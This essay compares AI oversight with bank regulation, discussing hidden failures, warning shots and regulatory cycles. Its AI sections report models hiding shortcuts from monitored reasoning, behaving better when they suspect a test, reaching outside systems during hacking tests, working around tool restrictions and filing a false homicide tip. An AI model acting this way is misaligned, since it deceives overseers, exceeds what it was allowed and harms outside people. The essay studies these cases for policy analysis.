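A fix can reduce visible failures by more than it reduces actual failures. Google's October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes an accidental experiment that showed this. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and, in one training run, mistakenly applied it to this written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have concluded that the penalty was working very well. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

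Bank supervisors have faced this problem too. Struggling banks that kept counting unpaid interest as income looked healthier than they were, and large banks have used their own risk models to make their capital ratios look better.

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. In October 2025 Anthropic chose not to publish its full honeypot results for Claude Haiku 4.5, the other model that it had trained on honeypots. According to a passage from the company's release report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real emergency. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, generally behaved somewhat better when it suspected a test. Upstox, a financial news site, reported that Anthropic believed this was not hiding any important problem, because the company also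 examined the model's internal workings and its behaviour in pilot deployments.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 30 of 1,000 test scenarios, and suspects it is being tested in 950 of the 1,000. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, the rate in real use is also 3 per cent. If the model breaks the rules only when it suspects nothing, all 30 cases fall among the other 50 scenarios, and the rate in real use could be as high as 60 per cent. The second case is extreme, but the overall test result would be the same in both.

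Even the methods that carry over best can be fragile. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its draft advice to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose from about 1 per cent back to 19 per cent.

The same fix can also affect different models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training and found that the models could end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. So some training does generalise widely, but a developer can't assume that any particular fix will.

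### Wentworth's argument

The alignment researcher John Wentworth predicted some of this in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He thinks humanity probably survives if iterative design (trial and error) works for AI, so people who want to reduce the danger should concentrate on the ways it could fail. In his view, these include more than a sudden takeoff or an AI that deliberately deceives its developers.

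Wentworth's main example is a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers soon write programs that fail silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers still have the same problems, and nobody fixes them because nobody in charge can see them. Wentworth says that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training AI, has the same flaw. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to earn high ratings. This corrects some faults but favours whatever faults the raters tend to overlook.

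Testing also fails when nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines someone asking an AI to design a cheap home fusion generator. It works as promised, but the owner never thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Sometimes the harm takes too long to appear. A useful test of leaded petrol, for example, would have had to run for decades. Other goals are hard to measure at all. Borrowing an argument from Paul Christiano, Wentworth points out that experiments can show how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help bring about the kind of society Bob wants.

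One commenter objected that Wentworth treats iterative design as something that either works or fails, when success is a matter of degree. Human feedback, for example, fixes some problems and hides others. If humanity survives above a certain level of success, more research of this kind might get us there. Wentworth answered that companies already fix the faults their customers notice, without help from alignment researchers, so extra work on the same methods would matter only if the problem were slightly too hard for ordinary commercial effort. He considers that unlikely and puts the probability that relying on iterative design fails to align AGI close to 1. The commenter replied that this is a different claim from the one in the post, which distinguishes worlds where iterative design works from worlds where it fails, because someone nearly certain of failure does not believe in both kinds.

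Another commenter argued that society already deals with organisations that hide their problems, because they lose customers and close. Banking only partly supports this. Many savings and loan associations did fail because of hidden losses, but they kept operating for years first, and the public paid for the delay.

The evidence since 2022 gives some support to the mechanism Wentworth describes. Training on honeypots was a milder version of the executive's bonus scheme, since it improved test results much more than it improved the model's behaviour elsewhere. The evidence gives less support to his near-certainty. Anthropic discovered the problem because it had other measures that the training had not distorted, and Chen and colleagues got fixes to carry over by using several benchmarks where one had failed. How well trial and error works therefore seems to depend partly on things developers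 control, such as how many independent measures they keep and whether they avoid training on them. However, this evidence includes only the hidden failures that somebody eventually found.

### The restaurant till

Even if some failures stay hidden, others might be obvious enough to teach developers in time. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, debated this online when GPT-3 was still a leading language model. Kokotajlo asked what such a warning shot might look like, and Shah made up an example.

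A company modifies a language model to take orders and payments in restaurants. Soon a customer discovers that the AI gives a free meal to anyone who tells it a sad story about a break-up. The company isn't worried, because it expects the system to adapt once losses begin. Two days later the trick still works, the losses have reached millions of dollars, and people go back to running the tills.

After a few months the engineers work out the cause. During training the AI could not change the price of a meal, but it could influence the tip, so it learned to value tips 100 times as much as other money. Customers who had tricked it often felt guilty and tipped generously, so the AI was doing well by its own standards. Safety researchers then use the case to illustrate the general danger that an AI can remain competent in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal.

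Kokotajlo objected that he found it hard to imagine an AI clever enough to have serious alignment problems but not clever enough to hide them. He also doubted that all problems would show up early, even if some did. And he pointed out that similar incidents had already happened, such as when an AI that was supposed to win a boat race went round in circles collecting bonus points instead. Shah partly agreed, but he usually reserved "warning shot" for failures with a significant economic cost, and the boat incident had influenced researchers without costing anyone much.

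They also disagreed about how long a diagnosis could take. Kokotajlo thought several months was too long. Shah replied that his example involved a fairly weak system, at a stage when AI had not yet sped up the economy, and that he expected research to work differently later. Kokotajlo also worried that companies might settle for a quick patch or a false explanation. For example, they might decide that the AI had made a mistake because it wasn't intelligent enough, and build a more intelligent one.

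His last objection has the most support from banking. He described a company with a powerful new model that critics consider dangerous. The company reasons that because progress has been gradual and no serious warning has come so far, any problem with this model will be mild, so it releases the model. Shah thought this quite likely to happen and said he would probably make a similar argument himself, though he would base it on how much earlier increases in scale had improved AI. He accepted that the stakes might justify extra caution. Expecting warnings can thus become a reason to take risks, much as the West Coast bank manager's experience of one property crash reassured him about the next.

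### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's disclosures in the second half of 2026 can be compared with Shah's example. On 30 July the company announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that the earliest incident dated from April and that two of the organisations had not noticed anything.

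Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, but the search missed a similar incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found it in August among further transcripts of tests with internet access, while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

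In October, Anthropic disclosed milder incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. In its Korean summary (2026), PyTorchKR stresses that the cases described in detail arose during ordinary tasks such as searching the web and filling in forms, and that in most of them Claude could not finish the task as instructed and worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal.

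In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields empty.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to an outside system by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August |
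| Access to three organisations' systems | From April | July |

In Shah's story, the company knew about the losses within days but needed months to explain them. In the 2026 incidents, detection was mostly slower than diagnosis. It took about seven months in the slowest case, whereas Anthropic published a detailed diagnosis six weeks after its first announcement. The free meals in Shah's story cost the restaurants money, so somebody was bound to notice, and when a bank cannot pay its depositors, people know the same day. In the real incidents, at least two of the organisations had noticed no harm, and Anthropic had to go looking for it.

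Anthropic's diagnosis also changed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the company's first explanation, that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the internet connected. This was true, and a company that wanted to protect its reputation could have stopped at that explanation. By September Anthropic had also identified two faults in the models. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it would do harm to complete a task. Anthropic also gave METR wide access so that METR could run its own investigation. This is better than Kokotajlo feared, at least for failures the company could admit with little harm to itself.

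A separate case shows that the internet connection was only part of the problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The hacking safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models were off, as they usually are in such tests. But Mythos 5 came out after Anthropic had adopted the broader alignment training that worked so well against blackmail, so it presumably had that training and still overstepped in a different kind of task.

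So far, the changes that Anthropic and AISI have announced mainly limit what a model can reach. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in these tests. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has checked its security and monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automatic monitor that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they take effect and alerts a person. These measures are sensible, and they took weeks to introduce, whereas banking reforms take years. But they don't make a model any more inclined to stop when it meets an obstacle. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the October cases, but it also accepts that people give Claude ambiguous tasks every day, and many of those people need it to use the live internet.

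## Why reform follows a crisis and is later loosened

Anthropic changed its testing practices within weeks of finding a problem, but bank rules change through politics, which usually takes years. Politicians have tended to tighten the rules after a crash and loosen them once business improves. The American law professors John Coffee and Roberta Romano disagree about which half of this cycle does more damage. Coffee worries more about the loosening, because it undoes good rules, while Romano's concern is that rules written hastily after a crash stay in place too long.

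### Coffee's account

Coffee starts from a problem that the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action*. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. Suppose a rule costs ten banks $100 million a year each and saves 100 million people $20 each. The public gains $2 billion and the banks lose $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each bank would spend $10 million on lobbyists to get rid of it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend $20.

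In normal times, the banks tend to win. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee describes how a crisis changes this by making many people angry at once, which gives ambitious politicians a reason to do the organising that the public can't do for itself. Congress passes a strong law. Then the anger fades and the politicians move on, but the industry's lobbyists remain. Regulators weaken the detailed rules and enforce them half-heartedly, and eventually Congress repeals parts of the law. Coffee calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

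Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, notes that the laws passed after the crash of 1929 survived largely intact for about half a century, whereas Congress and the regulators began cutting back the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 within a few years. The act also told regulators to restrict bonuses that reward bankers for taking short-term risks, but by 2018 they had only drafted elaborate rules and had not adopted any. He thinks the earlier crash produced more vivid villains. Systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others, is abstract by comparison, and few voters have strong feelings about exactly how high a capital requirement should be. Reducing systemic risk also means less lending, which borrowers and politicians of both parties dislike. Even the pension funds and unions that usually speak for investors may side with the banks, because they want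 the loans and the jobs.

Coffee expected Europe to keep its reforms for longer. No single party or election controls the European Union, so lobbyists can't undo a law by winning over one leader. The same fragmentation makes Europe slower to pass reforms.

### Romano's objection

Romano agrees that Congress passes its most important financial laws after crises, but objects that this is when it knows least. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* describes this pattern, which Romano calls an iron law. Congress acts before anyone understands what has happened, so it adopts ready-made proposals that often fit the problem badly. The resulting law is flawed, and the American system of checks and balances makes it hard to repeal.

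The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at several large companies, contains one of these ready-made proposals. It required auditors to vouch for each company's internal financial controls. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano traces this clause to a banking law of 1991, which Congress copied without considering whether it would suit companies of every size. The requirement was expensive for small companies, and Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest. Dodd-Frank was 848 pages long, compared with 31 for the law that created the Federal Reserve, and it required regulators to write 400 rules. By its first anniversary they had missed 104 deadlines. Romano suspects that legislators like to delegate this way because they can take the credit if the rules work and blame the regulators if they don't.

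Regulators make mistakes even when they have more time and expertise. The officials who negotiated the Basel capital standards had plenty of both, but their rules required little capital against mortgages and mortgage-backed securities, which encouraged banks worldwide to hold the assets that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Romano concludes that regulators will always make mistakes in an industry that changes this quickly, so the law should make mistakes easier to correct. She proposes a sunset clause, under which a law passed in a crisis would expire after five or six years unless Congress renewed it following a review by independent experts.

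Coffee objects that the industry would dominate such a review, and that officials usually fix the flaws in crisis laws anyway. Romano replies that if banks get their way with regulators in private, public hearings should make that harder. She adds that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers also lobby, and that businesses often disagree with one another. These are good answers about the review, but they don't address deadlock. Opponents of a rule now usually need both chambers of Congress and the president to repeal it, whereas under a sunset clause they could end it by blocking its renewal in one chamber.

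Romano and Coffee also disagree about whether loosening lasts. In *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano (2024) examined 25 major American banking laws passed since the Federal Reserve opened, ten of them during or soon after a crisis. She measured regulation by counting restrictive words in the federal banking rules. The count grew by an average of 17 per cent in the year after one of those ten laws, compared with 3 per cent after the others. Falls in the count were rare and brief. The largest came in the late 1990s, and new rules had more than reversed it by the early 2000s.

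Romano and Coffee could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because a word count measures how much regulation there is and is a poor measure of how strict it is. If Congress raises the size at which a bank comes under close supervision, many banks escape that supervision even though the rulebook stays the same length. Banks can therefore have more rules to follow than ever while facing weaker limits on the risks that matter most. Romano acknowledges that the count misses lax enforcement, and her main comparisons stop in 2012, before most of the loosening that concerns Coffee.

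### Loosening during booms

The pattern is much older than Dodd-Frank. *Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018) compares ten famous booms and busts, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the Spanish housing boom of the 2000s. In almost every case, the government loosened rules or supervision before or during the boom and tightened them after the crash. Britain, for example, restricted the formation of companies in 1720 and lifted the restriction in 1825, at the height of the next bubble.

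In Spain, much of the loosening was political favouritism more than deregulation. A 1985 law gave regional governments control of the *cajas*, local savings banks, and a 1997 court ruling gave them control over land use. They could then decide where developers built and who lent to them. Lending for construction and development rose from 8 per cent of GDP to nearly 30 per cent in ten years. The central bank was warning of a bubble by 2003, but an election was due in 2004 and the government did little. After the crash, Spain barred elected officials from the governing bodies of the *cajas* and moved their banking business into new commercial banks.

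Sweden fits the pattern least well. It also deregulated before its banking crisis in the early 1990s, but its supervisors did not become lax or corrupt during the boom, and its response to the crisis was milder. Dagher takes this as a hint that good government can dampen the cycle.

This evidence is limited because Dagher chose the ten cases for their spectacular crashes. If governments often loosen their rules and nothing much happens, a study like this won't show it.

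Politicians might overdo both the loosening and the tightening even if nobody lobbied them. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) shows this with a mathematical model in which voters can't judge financial products and want a politician who can. Suppose, for illustration, that the right capital requirement is 6 per cent if a new product is safe and 12 per cent if it is dangerous, and that a politician who can't tell should choose 9. A competent politician who knows that the product is safe could choose 6, but an incompetent one might gamble on 6 to look well informed. So the competent one goes down to 4, which is too risky for an incompetent politician to copy without knowing whether the product is safe. If the product is dangerous, the same reasoning pushes the requirement above 12. Voters who are optimistic in a boom and frightened after a crash already push policy back and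 forth, and politicians' wish to look competent pushes it further. In the model, this gets worse as voters become more polarised. The model shows that this mechanism is possible, but not how much of the real cycle it explains.

In his 2025 speech on the regulatory cycle, Barr argues that rules can weaken without anyone repealing them. During the 1920s American banks moved into property lending and, through affiliated companies, the stock market, but their capital requirements stayed the same. Congress also loosened the rules deliberately in the 1980s and around 2000. A 2000 law, for example, exempted privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) from almost all oversight. Barr's explanations for this weakening include lobbying, fast innovation and fading memory, since another crisis seems less likely as time passes.

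If failing to update a rule counts as weakening it, Barr's theory is hard to disprove, because after any crisis someone can find a rule that was out of date. The theory is still useful as a warning that a legislature may have to keep changing a rule to preserve the protection it voted for.

### What loosening does to an economy

The best evidence on whether loosening is a mistake comes from Grimm, Schularick and Verner (2026), in *Financial Liberalizations, Booms, and Crashes*. They avoid the weakness in Dagher's study by recording changes in bank regulation whether or not a crash followed. Using about 1,200 historical sources, they answered 21 yes-or-no questions about the rules in 18 advanced economies for nearly every year from 1946 to 2020, such as whether the authorities controlled interest rates on loans and whether foreign banks could enter the market. They found 279 changes that loosened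 the rules and 107 that tightened them.

Nine of the 21 questions concern rules that directly limit how much banks can lend, such as ceilings on credit, barriers to new banks and requirements to hold government bonds. The boom-and-bust cycle appeared only when governments loosened these rules. The table gives the estimated effects of loosening one of them.

| Time since the change | Estimated effect |
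| --- | --- |
| 3 years | GDP per person is 0.74% higher, and the chance that a crisis has begun is 2.8 percentage points higher |
| 5 years | Lending to households and firms is about 3.5% higher |
| 8 years | The gain in GDP has gone, and the chance that a crisis has begun is 9.8 percentage points higher |

In an average year, a country in the study had a 1.9 per cent chance of a banking crisis, or about 14 per cent over eight years. Loosening one rule would raise that to roughly 24 per cent. Much of the extra lending went into property and other businesses that sell only at home. Banks also came to rely less on deposits and more on other borrowing, which tends to be less stable.

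Britain abolished its controls on credit in 1971, and lending boomed, partly because people believed that property prices could only rise. The boom ended in a systemic banking crisis, and in late 1973 the government brought some of the controls back. The crisis was the first of its kind in any of the 18 countries since the Second World War, and it came after decades in which most of them had regulated lending tightly.

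Governments might loosen rules because they already expect a boom, in which case the loosening would not have caused it. To check this, Grimm and colleagues compared ten major episodes of loosening with a weighted average of similar countries that had not loosened their rules. Ten years later, lending was about 32 per cent higher than in the comparison group, and the chance of having had a crisis was about 29 percentage points higher. They also looked at changes made for reasons unrelated to the economy. In 1958, Germany's constitutional court struck down a rule that new pharmacies had to prove they were needed, and another court then applied the same reasoning to bank branches. Changes of this kind were also followed by faster lending, but there were only 17 of them. A causal link is plausible, but crises are rare and the estimates are uncertain.

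None of this settles whether loosening is a bad idea, because people also benefit from the good years. Grimm and colleagues compared the two using a standard formula for how much satisfaction people get from consumption:

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption and γ (gamma) measures how strongly people dislike risk. For example, a household might have an equal chance of consuming 20 per cent more or 20 per cent less than usual. If γ is 0, the household doesn't mind the gamble. If γ is 2, it would give up 4 per cent of its usual consumption to avoid the gamble, and if γ is 7.2, it would give up about 12 per cent.

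Grimm and colleagues found that, over fifteen years, loosening makes people better off on average if γ is below 7.2. Economists who study everyday choices and the wider economy usually put γ between 1 and 3, which favours loosening. Those who try to explain why shares earn so much more than safe assets often need values above 7.2, which favours keeping the rules. The gain is modest in any case, since with γ at 1, loosening one rule benefits people about as much as a permanent rise in consumption of a third of one per cent.

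The calculation treats the whole population as one average person, so it ignores that some people lose their jobs in a crisis and others don't. It also assumes that the economy survives. When γ is 1 or more, the loss in the formula grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, so even a tiny chance of losing everything would outweigh any gain from a boom. An AI failure that killed everyone would be a loss of this kind, so the favourable result for banks is not evidence for or against accepting such a risk.

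If a country can survive a bank crisis, though, its government could remember the last one clearly and still have a defensible reason to loosen its rules.

### The United States since 2018

In January 2018 Dagher wrote that the United States was probably about to begin a period of deregulation, which the Trump administration had already promised. Congress passed a law easing bank rules that year. Almasi and colleagues write that the law seemed to be aimed at small banks but gave some relief to all except the largest. It raised the threshold for the closest supervision from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion. Coffee, who opposes loosening, thought the old threshold was probably too low and the new one possibly too high.

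Silicon Valley Bank, with about $210 billion of assets, was between the two thresholds when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review, which Barr led, attributed the failure mainly to the bank's managers, who had ignored basic risks. It also found that supervisors had noticed problems but been slow to force the bank to fix them. It attributed this delay partly to the looser rules the Federal Reserve wrote after the 2018 law and to a less assertive style of supervision. The review acknowledged that stricter rules might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it stronger. Since Barr is also the main official arguing that loosening causes crises, the review is not independent support for his view.

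After the failure, regulators proposed in 2023 to raise capital requirements for large banks, but they have since changed course. In November 2025 they relaxed a limit on how much the largest banks can borrow relative to their total assets. In March 2026 they withdrew the 2023 plan and proposed a new one, according to *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government and welcomes the change. CFi.CN (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reports that the new plan would cut capital requirements by about 5 per cent, while the 2023 plan might have raised them by 20 per cent.

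The Federal Reserve has also changed its stress tests, which help determine how much capital each large bank needs. In September 2026, its board voted 6–1 to average each bank's results over two years and to ask for public comment on the scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) said this would make the tests more transparent and the requirements less volatile. Averaging delays the full effect of both increases and decreases in projected losses by a year. For example, if a bank's projected loss rises from 2 to 4 per cent of its assets, the average is 3 per cent in the first year.

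The final capital rules were close to completion in December. Gayed (2026), in the investors' newsletter *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, dates the board's final vote to 10 December. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that finishing the rules would help banks plan. The Federal Reserve is also considering adjusting its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years. Leaving a threshold unchanged can also tighten a rule, since inflation and growth push more banks over it.

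It is too early to know whether these changes will do harm. Grimm and colleagues recorded whether a country had capital rules, not how strict they were, and capital rules are not among the nine kinds whose loosening led to trouble. But American authorities hope their changes will produce $2.6 trillion of extra lending, and Grimm and colleagues warn that loosening that expands lending may carry the same risks. If these changes followed the average pattern in the study, the extra risk of a crisis would begin to show around 2029 and still be rising in the early 2030s, so a few years without a crisis would be little evidence that the changes were safe.

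A change of government, steady lobbying and honest disagreement about the cost of capital explain this episode better than forgetting does. Regulators withdrew the 2023 plan only three years after a large bank had failed, and Barr, who had investigated the failure, was still on the Federal Reserve's board.

### AI rules without a crisis

Governments and companies have loosened AI rules too, but no catastrophe came first. President Biden's executive order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about the models' training and share safety test results. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The European Union has postponed the parts of its AI Act that cover high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Officials argued that the technical standards companies needed were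 not ready. The delay is some evidence against Coffee's idea that Europe's divided politics protects its rules, though postponing a rule is milder than repealing it.

AI companies have also changed their own commitments. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Two months later OpenAI said it might relax some of its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models.

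Other changes have tightened safety requirements. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter protections for a new model because it couldn't rule out, as its policy at the time required, that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on schedule in August 2025. In September 2025 California passed a law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported the law while other companies lobbied against it, which fits Romano's point that an industry doesn't always lobby as one.

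So the record is mixed. The loosening looks like the second half of Coffee's cycle without the first, and it can't be explained by people forgetting a disaster. A few companies have a great deal at stake, the public's interest is spread across many people, and no crisis has yet given politicians enough reason to organise the public on a large scale. OpenAI's clause also reflects competitive pressure, since each company fears being the only one to slow down.

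If this reading is right, AI rules may be easier to loosen than bank rules. Defenders of Dodd-Frank can point to the 2008 crisis, but defenders of an AI rule have to rely on a forecast or a test result, and opponents can answer that nothing terrible has happened. In Romano's figures, banking regulation grew much less after ordinary laws than after crisis laws, which suggests that rules made without a crisis also tend to be weaker from the start.

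Barr's point about outdated rules applies especially to AI. The reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with less computing, so a fixed threshold would gradually have let dangerous models go unreported even if the order had stayed in force.

### What kind of AI failure would lead to action

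AI has not yet had a crisis that led to reform, but a serious failure might change that. It would have to happen early enough for governments to respond, and people would have to feel the harm as sudden and unexpected. They would also have to blame AI and want its development restrained as a result. Finally, somebody would need to have a workable policy ready.

The 2008 financial crisis met nearly all of these conditions. A pandemic that somebody started with the help of an AI model, which is an obvious candidate for an AI warning shot, would meet far fewer.

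| Condition | Financial crisis of 2008 | Pandemic started with AI's help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early enough to act on | Yes, before the next crisis | Uncertain, since governments would be busy with the disease while AI development went on |
| Felt by the public | Yes | Yes |
| Sudden and unexpected | Yes, for most people | Yes |
| Clearly the industry's doing | Largely | Hard to prove |
| Turns people against the industry | Yes | Doubtful, because AI would also help to develop treatments |

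Investigators still don't agree on where COVID-19 came from, and it would be even harder to show that an AI model had given crucial help in causing a pandemic. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet governments have not taken many of the cheap precautions that would reduce the harm from the next pandemic.

A cyberattack on essential services would be easier to link to AI, but the public might not care enough. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside cybersecurity remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline made a much bigger impression in America because drivers couldn't buy petrol, even though the hackers never reached the pipeline's controls. If attacks become a little worse each year, people may get used to them. Governments might also conclude that they need more AI for defence.

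Some people who want an immediate halt to developing more powerful AI conclude from this that a useful warning may never come, and that governments should act now. Their argument is strongest against people who plan to wait. But it sets a high bar for a useful warning, because a halt requires the public to have turned against AI development. A government that only wanted independent testing or compulsory incident reporting would need less public anger.

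Romano's criticism of crisis laws also applies to AI, because reform after a crisis depends on having a policy ready. Congress copied its auditing rule from a banking law because the text already existed. Campaigners who prepare AI rules in advance make it more likely that a legislature will act after a disaster, but also that it will adopt rules for a different disaster from the one that happened. A review date would help to correct such a mistake, but it would also give opponents a fixed day on which to end the rule.

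Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House are more hopeful about what a crisis could achieve. Governments can work on two of the conditions the group identified, expert understanding and capable institutions, before a crisis happens. Progress might also come from many small warnings instead of one large shock. The incidents of 2026 caused little harm and little public anger, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute still tightened their tests. However, they were not legally required to make these changes and could legally reverse them.

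## How activity moves outside the rules

A rule can stop protecting against a risk even if the government never weakens it, because the activity can move to where the rule does not apply. The economist Edward Kane used the term "regulatory dialectic" for the cycle in which a regulator imposes a rule, banks find a way around it, the regulator writes another, and banks begin looking for a way around the new rule.

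Kane (2012), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, distinguishes evading a rule, which means breaking it, from avoiding it, which means obeying its wording while defeating its purpose. He compares banks to clever children who keep to the letter of their parents' rules. Parents can punish a child for that anyway, but a regulator usually has to change the rule first, which takes much longer than finding the loophole.

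A loophole may become too popular to close. American deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, but a private network called CDARS gets around this limit by splitting large deposits among its members. A customer with $50 million needs 200 banks to insure it all. More than 3,000 institutions had joined by 2012, and Kane concluded that an innovation used that widely acquires something like squatters' rights.

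Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, proposed that bank managers adapt better than the agencies that oversee them, so when technology and markets change faster, banks respond sooner and regulators respond later. He offered this as a hypothesis to explain American banking in the 1960s and 1970s, but the reasoning isn't specific to banks.

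The British economist Charles Goodhart explains in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) why the pressure to move business outside the rules never goes away. An effective rule imposes costs on the firms it covers, which puts them at a disadvantage to firms just outside the regulatory perimeter, so business moves across it. The more effective the rule, the stronger the incentive to move.

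Rules also affect which business leaves. The Basel I agreement required the same capital for nearly all loans to companies, say 8 for every 100 lent. If a bank would have chosen to hold 3 against a safe loan and 10 against a risky one, the rule makes it hold 5 more against the safe loan and nothing extra against the risky one. So it sells the safe loan and keeps the risky one. Goodhart (2011), in *The Emerging New Architecture of Financial Regulation*, says that Basel I was threatening to turn good banks into bad ones in this way.

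### Moving to firms that the rule does not cover

American law used to cap the interest that banks and savings associations could pay on deposits. The caps did little harm while market rates were low. When inflation pushed market rates far above the caps in the 1970s, savers had a reason to move their money elsewhere. With a cap of 5 per cent and a market rate of 12 per cent, a saver with $10,000 in the bank gave up $700 a year.

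Money market funds offered a way around the cap. These funds pool savers' money and buy short-term debt issued by governments and large companies. Savers can withdraw whenever they like, much as they can from a bank, but the funds were not legally banks, so neither the cap nor deposit insurance applied.

Barr describes how the rapid growth of these funds put banks and savings associations under pressure. Congress eventually responded to avoidance of the caps by removing them so that these institutions could compete. It did not add adequate safeguards, and the risk-taking that followed fed the savings and loan crisis.

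The savers' money was now outside bank regulation but still in the financial system. By 2007 money market funds were lending heavily to vehicles that banks had set up, and in September 2008 the government had to create emergency lending facilities to support the funds.

### Changing the legal form

Those vehicles, called conduits, let a bank keep the risk of a loan while removing most of the loan from its capital calculation. A conduit was a separate company that bought loans and securities, which typically lasted three to five years. It raised the money by selling commercial paper, a kind of IOU that usually fell due within 30 days, and sold new paper to repay the old. Investors bought the paper because the bank guaranteed it.

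Regulators required full capital against a guarantee that covered bad loans, but little or none against one that only helped a conduit through a temporary shortage of cash. Banks therefore wrote guarantees of the second kind, promising to repay investors unless the conduit's assets were already in default. They defined default by signs that were slow to appear, such as a credit rating falling below a certain grade. The conduit's commercial paper matured so quickly that investors could nearly always be repaid before those signs appeared. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, found that no investor with such a guarantee lost money.

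In July 2004, American regulators issued a final rule that let a bank leave a conduit's assets out of its capital calculation and count only 10 per cent of a guarantee lasting a year or less (Federal Reserve Board, 2004). The table applies this rule to ordinary company loans, with a capital requirement of 8 per cent.

| | Loans on the bank's balance sheet | The same loans in a conduit |
| --- | --- | --- |
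| Value of loans | $100 million | $100 million |
| Amount that counts | $100 million | $10 million |
| Capital required | $8 million | $0.8 million |
| Bank's loss if the loans lose 5% | $5 million | $5 million |

A bank with $8 million of capital could support $100 million of loans on its balance sheet or $1 billion through conduits. A 5 per cent loss on the $1 billion would be $50 million, more than six times the bank's capital.

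American banks also had to pass a simpler test, which compared capital with total assets. In January 2003 the accounting standards board told banks to bring conduits onto their balance sheets, which would have increased the assets counted in this test. Banks could keep a conduit off by selling an outside investor a note that absorbed the conduit's expected losses, roughly 0.1 per cent of its assets. Bank of America's largest conduit had sold such notes by October. Citibank restructured conduits worth $93 billion and kept less than $1 billion of the assets on its books. The board had started its review in late 2001, after the energy company Enron collapsed with hidden debts in similar vehicles. It spent a little over a year on the rule, and large banks were avoiding it within nine months.

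The market for conduits' paper stopped growing during the review, then doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. In August 2007 investors began refusing to renew the paper, and by December the total had fallen to $833 billion. Only 2.5 per cent of the paper outstanding in July 2007 went into default. The banks bore most of the losses, which Acharya and colleagues estimate at $68 billion to $204 billion, depending on how badly the assets performed.

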